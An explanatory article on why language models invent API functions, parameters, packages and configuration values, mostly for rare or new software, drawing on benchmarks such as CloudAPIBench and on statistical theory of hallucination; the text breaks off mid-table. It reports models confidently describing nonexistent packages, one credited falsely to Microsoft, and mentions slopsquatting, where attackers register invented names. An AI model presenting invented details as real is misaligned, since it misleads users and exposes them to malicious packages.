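# Invented API details and configuration properties in language model answers: why rare specifics fail where common ones succeed

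## What counts as an invented API detail or configuration property

An invented API detail is a function, parameter, value or setting that a language model presents as real but that never existed. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools such as GitHub Copilot, are usually right about popular software. When asked about an obscure library or a rarely used setting, the same model may supply a name that nobody defined, often with no sign of doubt. Researchers usually call this hallucination, a word they also apply to invented court cases and book titles.

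Programmers usually build on libraries, which are bodies of ready-made code that other programs can use. They generally get a library as a package, a bundle with a name and a version number that a tool downloads from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of external Python libraries at over 590,000. The API, or application programming interface, of a library or online service is the set of functions, parameters and permitted values through which a program uses it. A function is a named operation, and its signature is the line that gives its name and the parameters it accepts.

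Many programs also read a configuration file, a text file of named settings and their values. These settings are called configuration properties, or keys. A schema is a machine-readable list of the names, types and values that an API or a configuration format accepts. A tool can use a schema to check a file without running the program, but the check is only as strict as the schema.

### Two small cases

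JSON is a common text format for exchanging data, and Python comes with a module for reading and writing it. The module's function `json.dumps` turns a Python object into JSON text. Python's *json* documentation gives it nine named options, among them `sort_keys`, which puts the entries of a dictionary in order of their keys. Someone who wants the entries in order of their values might expect a matching option:

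```
json.dumps(data, sort_keys=True)
json.dumps(data, sort_values=True)
```

The first line works, but the second fails because `json.dumps` has no `sort_values` option. `sort_values` is still an ordinary name in Python code, because pandas, a popular library for data tables, has a method with that name.

In the second line, `json.dumps` itself accepts the unknown option because its signature ends in a catch-all, `**kw`, which collects any option the signature does not name. As Nowikowski (2012) explained in *Document json "sort_keys" parameter properly*, a message on Python's bug tracker, the function internally creates a `JSONEncoder` object and passes arguments on to it. That object has no catch-all, so Python raises an error there. The error occurs only when the line runs, so a mistake in a seldom-used part of a program could go unnoticed for a long time. The programmer can get the intended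 order by sorting the dictionary first, because the encoder keeps the order it receives.

The other case is a configuration property. Docker runs programs in containers, which are isolated environments that include whatever the programs need. Docker Compose starts several containers from one configuration file, and each service in the file can have a `restart` property. Docker documents four values for it: `no`, `always`, `unless-stopped` and `on-failure`, which can include a limit on retries, as in `on-failure:3`. Docker has no `on-crash` value, although the name would make just as much sense in English.

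A schema check would not catch `on-crash`, because the *Compose Specification*, the schema for these files, requires only that the value of `restart` be a string. The permitted values appear only in a description meant for human readers. Docker's published source code shows that the engine running the containers rejects an unknown restart policy and prints the four valid ones. The schema does restrict another property, `cgroup`, to `host` or `private`, so an invented value there would fail the schema check at once.

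Both wrong names are illustrations, not recorded model output. `json.dumps` and Compose are so widely used that a current model would very likely get them right. The same kind of error is much harder to spot in a library the reader has never used.

### Kinds of invention

Models' inventions vary in size, which affects when anyone notices them. The largest kind is a whole package. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) studies how models respond to programming requests that nobody could fulfil, such as one for the Rust package `serde_ultra`. No such package exists, but a popular one named `serde` does.

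| Kind | Invented example | Real counterpart | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | `serde_ultra` | `serde` | At download, unless someone has since registered the name |
| Function | `json.dumps_sorted(data)` | `json.dumps(data, sort_keys=True)` | When the line runs |
| Parameter | `sort_values=True` | None; sort the data first | When the line runs |
| Value | `restart: on-crash` | `restart: on-failure` | At the engine's check, after passing the schema |
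| Configuration key | `restart_on_crash: true` | `restart: on-failure` | At the schema check |

Some invented properties never cause a visible error. The Compose schema rejects unknown keys under a service, but it accepts any key that begins with `x-`, a prefix reserved for users' own notes. An invented `x-restart-delay: 5s` would pass the check and do nothing. The schema also accepts any option name under a logging driver.

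### Lookalikes, and the "perfect debugger" test

Three other kinds of mistake are easy to confuse with invention.

Outdated details were once valid. Python's `json.loads`, which reads JSON text, accepted an option named `encoding` until Python 3.9 removed it. Code that still passes `encoding` now fails with the same kind of error that `sort_values` would produce. Readers cannot tell from the error message whether an option was removed or never existed, but they can check the documentation's change notes. In a milder case, Compose files used to open with a `version` line, which the schema now marks as deprecated and ignored.

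Whether a detail exists depends on the version, so an outdated reference can also make a real detail look invented. Docker's current reference describes a key named `pre_start`, which needs Compose 5.3.0 or later. One packaged copy of the *Compose Specification* lists the sibling keys `post_start` and `pre_stop` but lacks `pre_start`, so a checker that relied on this copy would report a real key as an invention.

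Other errors put a real detail in the wrong place or use it for the wrong purpose. Docker's *Compose Deploy Specification* defines `max_attempts`, a limit on restart attempts, in the `restart_policy` block inside `deploy`. The schema rejects it if it is written directly under a service. A similar error is possible in the JSON example. Ippolito (2015), in *json.dumps should accept key function for sort_keys*, pointed out that simplejson, a separate library, had offered `item_sort_key` since 2012. This option takes a function that decides the order of the entries, so it can sort them by value. The standard module has no such option. The two libraries are easy to confuse because the examples in simplejson's documentation import it under the name `json`, which makes calls to it look exactly like calls to the standard module.

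A real API detail used for the wrong purpose may cause no error. If the user wanted the entries ordered by value and the model wrote `sort_keys=True`, the program runs but orders them by key. The call is valid because the function exists and the arguments fit its signature. Zhuo and colleagues label such cases "intent misuse" and distinguish them from "hallucination misuse", where the method or parameter does not exist. Their example of intent misuse is a call to an absolute-value function where the task needed the magnitude of a vector.

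The last thing that can be mistaken for an invented detail is an ordinary bug. The `indent` option of `json.dumps` accepts either a number of spaces or a string to use as the indentation. A programmer who writes `indent="4"` but meant the number 4 has used only real names, but gets lines that begin with the character 4, so a list containing 1 comes out as a list containing 41.

Dasu and colleagues propose a test for telling bugs from inventions: could a perfect debugger fix the code without changing what it is grounded in? A quicksort (a standard sorting method) with a wrong boundary passes because the method is real and the fix is small. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` fails because that module does not exist, so the programmer has to replace the import. By the same reasoning, `indent="4"` is a bug, since removing the quotation marks fixes it, while `sort_values` is an invention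 and has to be removed.

The test separates references to something missing from ordinary bugs, but it doesn't separate invented details from outdated or misplaced ones. The outdated `encoding` option also has to be removed, as does the misplaced `item_sort_key` in a call to the standard module. Telling these cases apart requires checking the version history for outdated details and the neighbouring functions, blocks and libraries for misplaced ones.

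Cases where the model uses a real name for the wrong purpose are borderline. Dasu and colleagues treat them as errors if the chosen function could meet the requirement under some reading, and as hallucinations if the model claims behaviour the function does not have. By that rule, `sort_keys=True` with a comment that it sorts by value would be a hallucination, even though every name in it exists.

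Researchers draw these lines differently. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), which concerns moving code from an old API to a new one, distinguishes "invented members" from "misplaced members" (valid methods called on the wrong object) but counts both as hallucinations. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) also includes wrong data types, which many programmers would call plain bugs. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark that pairs correct code with hallucinated code, includes a call to `column` with the option `nullable=False`. In SQLAlchemy, the function `column` does not accept that option, but the separate `Column`, with a capital C, does, so one could fairly call this a misplaced detail.

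*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) surveys earlier classification schemes. Some group failures by what the code conflicts with (the user's intent, the surrounding project or known facts), others by the error that appears at run time, and others by type of defect. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore often not comparable, even when the studies cover the same models.

### How a model produces a name

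A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The name `sort_keys` might take two or three, depending on the model. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually among the most probable, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Those probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large amount of public text and code, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Chat assistants also go through a later stage in which people, other models or automatic tests grade whole answers, and further training makes highly graded answers more likely. Much of an assistant's orderly, helpful manner comes from this stage. Zhuo and colleagues note that some completion tools inside code editors skip it and predict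 the next tokens directly.

Suppose a model is completing `json.dumps(data, sort_`. Public code contains this line followed by `keys` many times, so `keys` should receive nearly all of the probability. Now suppose the function belongs to a library that appears in only a handful of public files. The model has had little or no chance to learn that function's parameters, but it has seen many examples of how programmers name parameters in general. Several endings, such as `values`, `order` and `by`, may then be about equally probable. The model has to finish the name after `sort_`, and whichever ending it produces will look like something a programmer might have chosen.

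Without tools, a model generates real and invented names by the same calculation, using only the numerical parameters it learned in training. It doesn't consult a list of names that exist. Developers can give a model tools, such as a documentation search, a package manager or the ability to run code. An answer can then rest on an actual lookup, provided the lookup takes place and covers the detail in question.

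A language model's wrong answer often has the same form and tone as a right one, whereas people who don't know something often get vague, hedge or stop. Dasu and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3, a model with 428 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), how to clean up user-supplied web content with the npm package `@secure-io/sanitize`. The package does not exist, but the model described it as a lightweight library from Microsoft, gave an installation command and documented its options. The mention of Microsoft is arguably the worst part, because it takes away a reader's reason to check. Anyone who runs the command installs whatever somebody may have registered under that name. Registering such names to attack people is known as slopsquatting.

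The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a name they had also made up, for a supposed npm package that loads settings from a file. The model gave an installation command, a usage example, three commented options, a TypeScript version and a reminder not to commit `.env` files to version control. The reminder is good advice, and the three options, `path`, `encoding` and `debug`, exist in the real package `dotenv`. A correct answer about `dotenv` would have looked almost the same.

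## Benchmarks that count how often each API appears in public code

If models invent names because they saw too few real examples in training, they should make more errors on APIs that are rarer in public code. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, labels each function with its API frequency, the number of times it occurs in a large collection of public code.

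### How CloudAPIBench works

The benchmark consists of 622 short Python tasks, each requiring a single function from the AWS or Azure libraries. These libraries suit the purpose because they are very large and programmers use some of their functions far more often than others.

Each task gives the model the beginning of a program, which imports the library, connects to one service, has a comment describing the next step, and stops just before the call. In one task, the program connects to IAM, the AWS service for users and permissions, and the model must add a user to a group. The correct call is `add_user_to_group`, a high-frequency function. In a low-frequency Azure task, the model must use `send_dtmf_tones` to send keypad tones to the current phone call.

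To get the frequencies, the researchers searched The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of source code for training models, looking only at files related to the provider. For AWS, these were files that import `boto3` or `botocore`, the two main Python libraries for AWS, or that have "aws", "boto" or "amazon" in their path. They counted every definition or call of a function with a matching name. Functions with 0 to 10 occurrences went into the low bin, those with 11 to 100 into the medium bin, and the rest into the high bin.

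Models might fail on rare functions because those functions are more complicated to call. To limit this problem, the researchers tried to pick functions with a similar spread of required arguments in every bin. They used a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to turn the official descriptions into short comments, and fixed the faults they noticed. Where several functions would do the job, they listed all the alternatives they could think of.

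The researchers scored the calls without running anything in the cloud. For each function, they built a stub, an empty function with the real signature, and checked whether the model's call would bind to it. Binding fails if the call leaves out a required argument or passes one that the signature does not have. A call to a different function also fails, unless that function is a listed alternative. Each model got one attempt per task and always chose the most probable next token.

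### Results by frequency

The team tested twelve models, and for all of them the share of valid calls fell from the high bin to the medium bin and again to the low bin. The table shows seven of them, with the parameter count in billions (B) where the model's name includes it.

| Model | High frequency (over 100) | Medium (11 to 100) | Low (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
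| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 87.80% | 69.33% | 32.21% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80% | 52.67% | 12.36% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02% | 22.67% | 5.24% |

Model size matters much less for common functions than for uncommon ones. DeepSeekCoder-33B beats the 1.3-billion-parameter version by 11 points in the high bin, 47 in the medium bin and 30 in the low bin. General programming skill does not close the gap either. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 90.2% of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, but failed on most of the rare functions.

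The percentages fit a split of 205 high-frequency, 150 medium-frequency and 267 low-frequency tasks. By that count, GPT-4o failed 164 of the low-frequency tasks. It called a nonexistent function in 87 of them, the right function with the wrong set of arguments in 55, and a real function that does something else in 22. For the largest model in each of the five families tested, nonexistent functions made up 53% to 59% of low-frequency failures. The share of failures with invented details must be somewhat higher, because some of the wrong argument sets include parameters that don't exist.

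The published examples resemble the invented names in the previous section. One Azure task is to get the latest upgrade details of a "compose deployment". The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`, but Google's CodeGemma-7B wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which is more or less the task's comment turned into a function name. The same model also made an error with a high-frequency function, `complete_lifecycle_action`, passing `LifecycleHookToken` where the real parameter is `LifecycleActionToken`.

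These rates do not measure how often an assistant will fail in a developer's daily work, because the benchmark deliberately includes many rare functions, whereas most programs mainly call common ones.

### Functions that exist in only one project

CloudAPIBench's low bin still includes functions that may appear a few times in a model's training data. A company's internal code is a more extreme case, because its functions normally never appear in public. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 code snippets from an internal project at Huawei, half with a call to a third-party library and half with a call to a function defined in the project. Four open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters had to supply the calls. On average, the models hallucinated in 12.75% of the third-party calls and 85.25% of the project-specific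 ones. The larger models did only slightly better than the smaller ones.

The gap is striking, but the comparison is crude. It has only two groups, and the paper's definition of hallucination also covers misuse of real functions and wrong arguments. The models were also given only the snippet, while the function was defined elsewhere in the project, so a new employee with the same snippet would have had to look up the name.

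An example from a public Java project in the same paper shows a model falling back on a common naming convention. A class named `Reaction` has a method `setReact`, which stores a value, and a method `willReact`, which reads it. CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact` instead of `willReact`. Java programmers usually pair `set` with `get`, so this would have been a good guess in most projects.

Lack of exposure does not explain all the hallucinations in the Huawei data. When the researchers put the valid function names into the prompt (the text the model receives), the four models still hallucinated in about 44% of the project-specific calls. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so some of these errors may have occurred because the models used the prompt poorly.

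### Rare, new or hard to guess

CloudAPIBench shows a correlation between how often an API appears in public code and how often models' calls to it are valid. Concluding that rarity causes the failures requires ruling out other factors that vary with frequency.

The most serious of these is newness. The low bin starts at zero, so it includes functions released too late to appear in The Stack v2, even if they later became popular. The paper's opening example is a recently released AWS function for which StarCoder2-15B invents a call. Jain and colleagues do not split the low bin by release date, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from old, unpopular functions and how much from new ones.

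This weakens the claim that models fail on unpopular functions. It does less to weaken the claim that they fail on functions they have seen few examples of, because new and unpopular functions are both scarce in the training data. The difference matters mainly for predictions. If models fail on these functions because they are new, the next generation will have learned them and will fail on newer ones instead, but if the cause is unpopularity, models may keep failing on the same functions for years.

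A study of Java by Wu, He and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*, comes close to separating rarity from newness. The researchers asked models to list up to five methods for each of the 2,397 classes in a 2016 release of the Java 8 standard library, and repeated every request ten times. The library's methods were all public long before the models were trained, so none of them was new. Even so, 58.1% of the methods listed by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, did not match the documentation. This figure overstates invention because an answer that only left out the return type also counted as wrong. In a sample of 384 of GPT-3.5's errors, the researchers found 197 fabricated names.

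Wu and colleagues measured popularity by the number of GitHub repositories that import the package a method belongs to. For GPT-3.5, the average was about 50,000 repositories for correct methods and 17,000 for incorrect ones. Across packages, popularity had a moderate correlation of −0.43 with the share of wrong answers. MagiCoder, a small open model, showed a similar pattern. So accuracy tends to rise with popularity even where newness plays no part, though the measure is coarse because it counts an obscure class in a popular package as popular.

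The Java data also point to a different confound, the length of the name. Longer method signatures went with more errors (a correlation of 0.35), and length was itself correlated with popularity. CloudAPIBench balances the number of required arguments but not the length of names, and its low-frequency examples include some very long ones. A long name gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and it may be harder to guess from a description because several other wordings would fit equally well. Some of the drop in the low-frequency bin could therefore come from name length, but only because the model doesn't already know the names. When Jain and colleagues put the correct function's name and argument list into the prompt, StarCoder2-3B went from 41.80% valid calls to 86.82% over the whole benchmark, so the model could write most of the calls once it had that information.

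The remaining problems with CloudAPIBench do less to undermine its main finding:

- The researchers counted functions by name, and different services share names. Lambda, DynamoDB and ECS, for example, are three AWS services that each have a `tag_resource` function, with different argument names. A seldom-used version of such a function would get the count of all of them together. Errors of this kind put some functions in the wrong bin, which would more likely blur a real gradient than create a false one.
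- OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so for that model The Stack v2 is only a stand-in. For StarCoder2, however, The Stack v2 is the training collection itself. StarCoder2-15B loses 64 points between the high and low bins, against 55 for GPT-4o, so the gradient does not depend on the stand-in.
- Binding a call to a stub tests the names of the arguments but not their values, and it cannot show whether the call achieves its purpose. An invented value for a real parameter would pass. The published rates of valid calls are therefore upper limits on correct ones in every bin. This limits what the benchmark covers, but it gives no reason to doubt the gradient.

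Evidence from outside programming also supports frequency as a cause. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) follows one model through training and compares its recall of general facts with an estimate of how often each fact occurs in the training text. The model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and this relationship appeared early and grew stronger as training went on. This is still a correlation, and it concerns general facts, not function names, but it is what one would expect if models learn facts through repetition.

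The reverse case is software that is popular but changes quickly. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python files that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written for frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen, which developers use to build applications on top of language models. The maintainers of these frameworks often move components. In 84 of the files, there was at least one error in the import lines, which load library code. Inventions were a minority of the errors. The researchers counted 93 imports of a real component from the wrong place and 28 imports of something nonexistent.

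GPT-5.2 made the same sort of mistake in the paper's opening example. It imported LangChain's `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, although the component had moved to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. This suggests that changes to a popular library mainly lead models to give outdated or misplaced details, while models invent more details when an API is rare in public code. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the two studies used different models and definitions.

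### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly varied the popularity of whole programming languages. This comparison is much less precise, since a model unfamiliar with a language may fail before it chooses a function. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated the same exercises into nine languages and ran each model ten times. The table shows the share of attempts that passed all tests on the hardest set, of 227 exercises, for GPT-4o and for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

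| Language | Public GitHub repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.67% | 88.94% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.30% | 86.39% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.02% | 80.13% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.42% | 69.12% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.79% | 83.96% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.42% | 73.17% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.25% | 52.07% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.97% | 0.18% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.88% | 1.10% |

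The scores do not fall in proportion to the number of repositories. Python has more than a hundred times as many repositories as Haskell, but o3-mini does almost as well in Haskell. Lua beats R in 11 of the study's 12 comparisons despite having about half as many repositories, possibly because Lua looks more like Python. Scores drop sharply between Racket and Gleam. A model seems to need only a modest number of examples, especially if it can draw on a similar language, but it does poorly with almost none.

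Gleam and MoonBit are also new. Their first stable versions came out in 2024, after the training data of both OpenAI models ended. Most of the failures in these two languages, including about two-thirds of GPT-4o's, were syntax errors, where the code broke the language's basic grammar. The bottom rows of the table are therefore weak evidence about invented functions.

A similar comparison, *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), includes rare languages that are old. It tested five models on 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.81% in Python, 24.31% in Erlang and 20.82% in Racket. Erlang dates from the 1980s and Racket from the 1990s, so newness cannot account for these gaps. Two models solved none of the problems in Erlang, which looks more like a systematic fault in the format of their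 answers than ignorance of the language.

The same researchers had coding tools based on Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 build 17 small applications with six combinations of frameworks. The tools usually succeeded within three attempts using Django, or React with Express, but often needed more than five, or failed, using Svelte with FastAPI or SolidJS with Actix. Gu and colleagues attribute this to popularity. That explanation is doubtful for Svelte with FastAPI, because their own figures show that FastAPI has slightly more GitHub stars (a rough sign of popularity) than Django. FastAPI is younger than Django, and it may rarely be paired with Svelte even though both are well known.

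*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a later measurement for individual libraries. Private libraries are hard to study in public, so the paper used two recent libraries, `ndonnx` and `numba-cuda`, that the models were unlikely to have seen in their current form. Without documentation, DeepSeek-V3 passed 27% of the tasks for the first and 30% for the second. These figures overstate its ability to use the libraries, because some of its solutions passed the tests without using the library at all. With exact descriptions of the required functions, it still passed only 38% and 39%. The study cannot separate the two explanations either, because its libraries are both little known and new, and it has no popular library for comparison.

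*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests the most recent models in this group of studies. It sets 80 problems in five "esoteric" languages, which people design as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck programs, for instance, use only eight symbols. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. These languages are deliberately difficult as well as rare, and their rarity does not predict how they rank by score. Befunge-98 had a higher top score than Brainfuck, although it has only 86 tagged repositories on GitHub and Brainfuck has 2,028.

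The strongest models score much higher when they can use tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, a follow-up from June 2026, reports on models working as agents that can run code and keep files. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, averaged over four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the agents wrote Python programs that generated the code. Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, solved only 11.3% under the same conditions. A low score without tools is therefore a poor guide to what a strong agent can do when it can test its work, but it is still relevant to the many answers that models give without checking anything.

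Together, the later studies show that scarcity still hurt the models of early 2026 when they worked without tools, at least at the level of whole languages. None of them counts how often individual functions occur in public code, so they don't show how steeply performance now falls as functions get rarer, and they provide no current equivalent of GPT-4o's 38.58%. Models can probably handle rarer functions now, given how much larger models gained on uncommon functions in CloudAPIBench, but that is an extrapolation from models of 2024. Configuration properties are a bigger gap in the evidence. CloudAPIBench and the later studies all test program code, and none considers how often a setting such as Docker's `restart` appears in public files.

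## Theory: why rare facts get guessed and guesses sound sure

Models fail on rare names partly for a statistical reason, which would apply to any system that learns to imitate text from a sample. The argument begins with a way to estimate how much a sample has missed.

### What a sample has missed

Suppose someone collects 10,000 mentions of configuration options from public files. A few options, such as Docker's `restart`, occur hundreds of times, while 1,500 options occur exactly once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next mention is of an option not in the collection. It divides the number of options that occur once by the total number of mentions, which here gives 1,500 out of 10,000, or 15%. Alan Turing had the idea, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species.

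To see why it works, suppose we set aside one of the 10,000 mentions at random. There is a 15% chance that its option appears nowhere in the other 9,999, because 15% of the mentions name an option that occurs only once. If all the mentions come independently from the same source, the chance that a new mention names an option missing from the whole collection is also about 15%.

The estimate applies to mentions rather than to distinct options. If the collection covered 2,500 different options, those that occurred once would be 60% of the options but only 15% of the mentions. The estimate also doesn't give the names of the missing options.

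Such one-off facts persist even in training data the size of the public web. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give two reasons. First, developers work hard to remove duplicates from training data, so a documentation page that fifty websites have copied may count only once. Second, many natural collections have a long tail, meaning that a few items are very common and a great many are very rare. In such collections, a constant fraction of the items often occurs exactly once, however large the collection gets.

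*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists the long tail among the causes of hallucination that earlier researchers had proposed, alongside overconfidence and the randomness in how software picks tokens. The most common explanation was false or outdated training data.

### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala asked whether a model would still hallucinate if its training data were perfect. In their simplified world, nothing changes over time, each document states at most one fact, and every statement in the training data is true. The model writes without a prompt. The result depends on three further assumptions:

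- There are far more plausible false statements than true ones.
- The facts are arbitrary, so the training data give no hint as to which unseen statements are true. In the simplest version, all of them are equally likely to be.
- The model is calibrated. Statements to which it gives a certain probability occur about that often, on average, in the kind of text it learned from.

In the configuration options example, about 15% of new mentions would be of options missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to missing options. It has no way to separate the real ones from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of the 15% goes to options that do not exist.

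The formal result has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

```
hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once
                     − miscalibration
                     − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones)
                     − 7/√n
```

where n is the number of training documents. For a perfectly calibrated model, 10,000 mentions and a million false options for every true one, the bound comes to just under 8%, because the last term alone takes away 7 points. With a million mentions and the same share of one-off facts, it is about 14.3%.

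There is no such bound for facts that occur more than once. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to books and articles, which models often invent. Most publications appear in several places, so these errors are not statistically inevitable. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model must store many kinds of information in a fixed number of parameters.

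The theory relies on calibration, which Kalai and colleagues show arises naturally from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If a model gave a whole group of statements too much or too little probability, scaling that group's probability down or up would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the mismatch. The theory has little to do with a model producing one word at a time.

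Neither paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

### Is this answer valid?

The 2025 paper extends the theory to models that receive a prompt and can say "I don't know". Its main step is a reduction, which proves that generating valid answers is at least as hard as answering yes or no to "Is this a valid answer?"

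Any language model can serve as a judge of validity. Take a test set in which half the answers are valid and the other half are random errors. Count an answer as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. The share of these judgements that are wrong is the misclassification rate. Then, approximately,

```
rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate
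```

A model that misjudges 10% of the test set would therefore generate errors at least about 20% of the time. The rate doubles because each half of the test set contributes separately. An error that the model wrongly accepts has a probability above the threshold, so the model will sometimes generate it. Valid answers that the model wrongly rejects have low probability, but calibration means that low-probability answers as a group still get the same total probability as they have in real text. The group contains too few valid answers to account for this total, so most of it goes to errors. The exact bound also subtracts both a term for miscalibration and the ratio of valid answers to errors.

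For arbitrary facts, the paper recovers the earlier result in terms of the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The paper also shows that some calibrated model could get close to this lower limit in this simple setting.

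The bound is loose for small samples. With 10,000 examples, its correction for sample size is about 90 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. With 100 million, the correction is about 1.5 points. If there are many possible wrong answers, a singleton rate of 15% would then imply an error rate of at least about 13.5%.

Birthdays are a good example because each one has 364 wrong alternatives and follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because the correct date is in autumn.

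Models also make errors when the question contains the information they need. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got it right. Such reasoning can't help much with a parameter name the model never learned, because the name is not in the question.

### Names that follow conventions

API names are much less arbitrary than birthdays. A model that had never seen the AWS function `add_user_to_group` might well produce it from the comment "add a user to a group". This weakens the bound, which subtracts two divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If only four endings are plausible after `sort_`, three are wrong, so the bound subtracts two-thirds and the theory no longer guarantees any errors.

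Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, come closest to a theory of guessable names, although their subject is scientific discovery. They drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They place a "frontier" between the facts in the training data and arbitrary falsehoods, made up of statements that the data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If a fraction γ of the model's frontier guesses is right on average, the ratio of right guesses (discoveries) to wrong ones (hallucinations) is γ/(1 − γ), which is one to one at γ = 0.5.

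Suppose again that 15% of a model's answers concern options it has never seen. It guesses their names, always following sensible conventions, and 40% of the guesses happen to be right. Then 6% of all its answers give a correct name it has never seen, and 9% give an invented one. If some of its guesses are less sensible, the invented share goes up.

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on data with different shares of one-off facts and had them propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. More one-off facts led to more correct discoveries. The experiments did not involve software, and it is unclear how large γ would be for API names. γ probably varies a lot between libraries, since some follow their own conventions strictly and others have grown over many years without any.

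The conventions that help a model guess correctly also make its wrong guesses convincing. Each training example adjusts the same internal numbers a little. A pattern shared by thousands of libraries gets thousands of adjustments in the same direction, while an exception in an obscure library may get one or two. When the model reaches a call to the obscure library, the surrounding code looks much like code for the common ones, so the general pattern can outweigh the little it has learned about the exception. This is overgeneralisation, the same kind of mistake as a child saying "goed" instead of "went". CodeLlama-7B seems to have made this mistake when it wrote `getReact` where the Java project had `willReact`.

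This can produce errors with high confidence. In a made-up example, 1,000 obscure libraries each have an option for a time limit. The option is called `timeout` in 900 of them and something else in the other 100, and the model has learned nothing about any of them individually. The best it can do is give `timeout` a probability of 90% every time, which is perfectly calibrated. If the software always picks the most probable name, the model is right for 900 libraries and wrong for 100, with the same 90% confidence in both groups. A programmer is likely to miss the mistake, because they would have guessed `timeout` too.

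### Why the guess comes without a hedge

The probabilities explain which name a model writes, but they don't fully explain the assured tone, which probably comes partly from the training text. People who write documentation usually know the software, and they seldom stop mid-sentence to say they don't know. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to produce such a retraction if its training data contain none. Code leaves even less room for doubt, because a call needs an exact name. A programmer can flag a doubtful name in a comment, but the call itself looks the same as one the programmer is sure of.

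The later training on graded answers could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages it. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that guesses when unsure therefore scores higher than one that knows exactly the same things but doesn't guess.

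"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and succeeds only if its changes pass the tests. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its scoring guide may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score of an answer is

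```
p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
```

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows what this means for a guess with a 60% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
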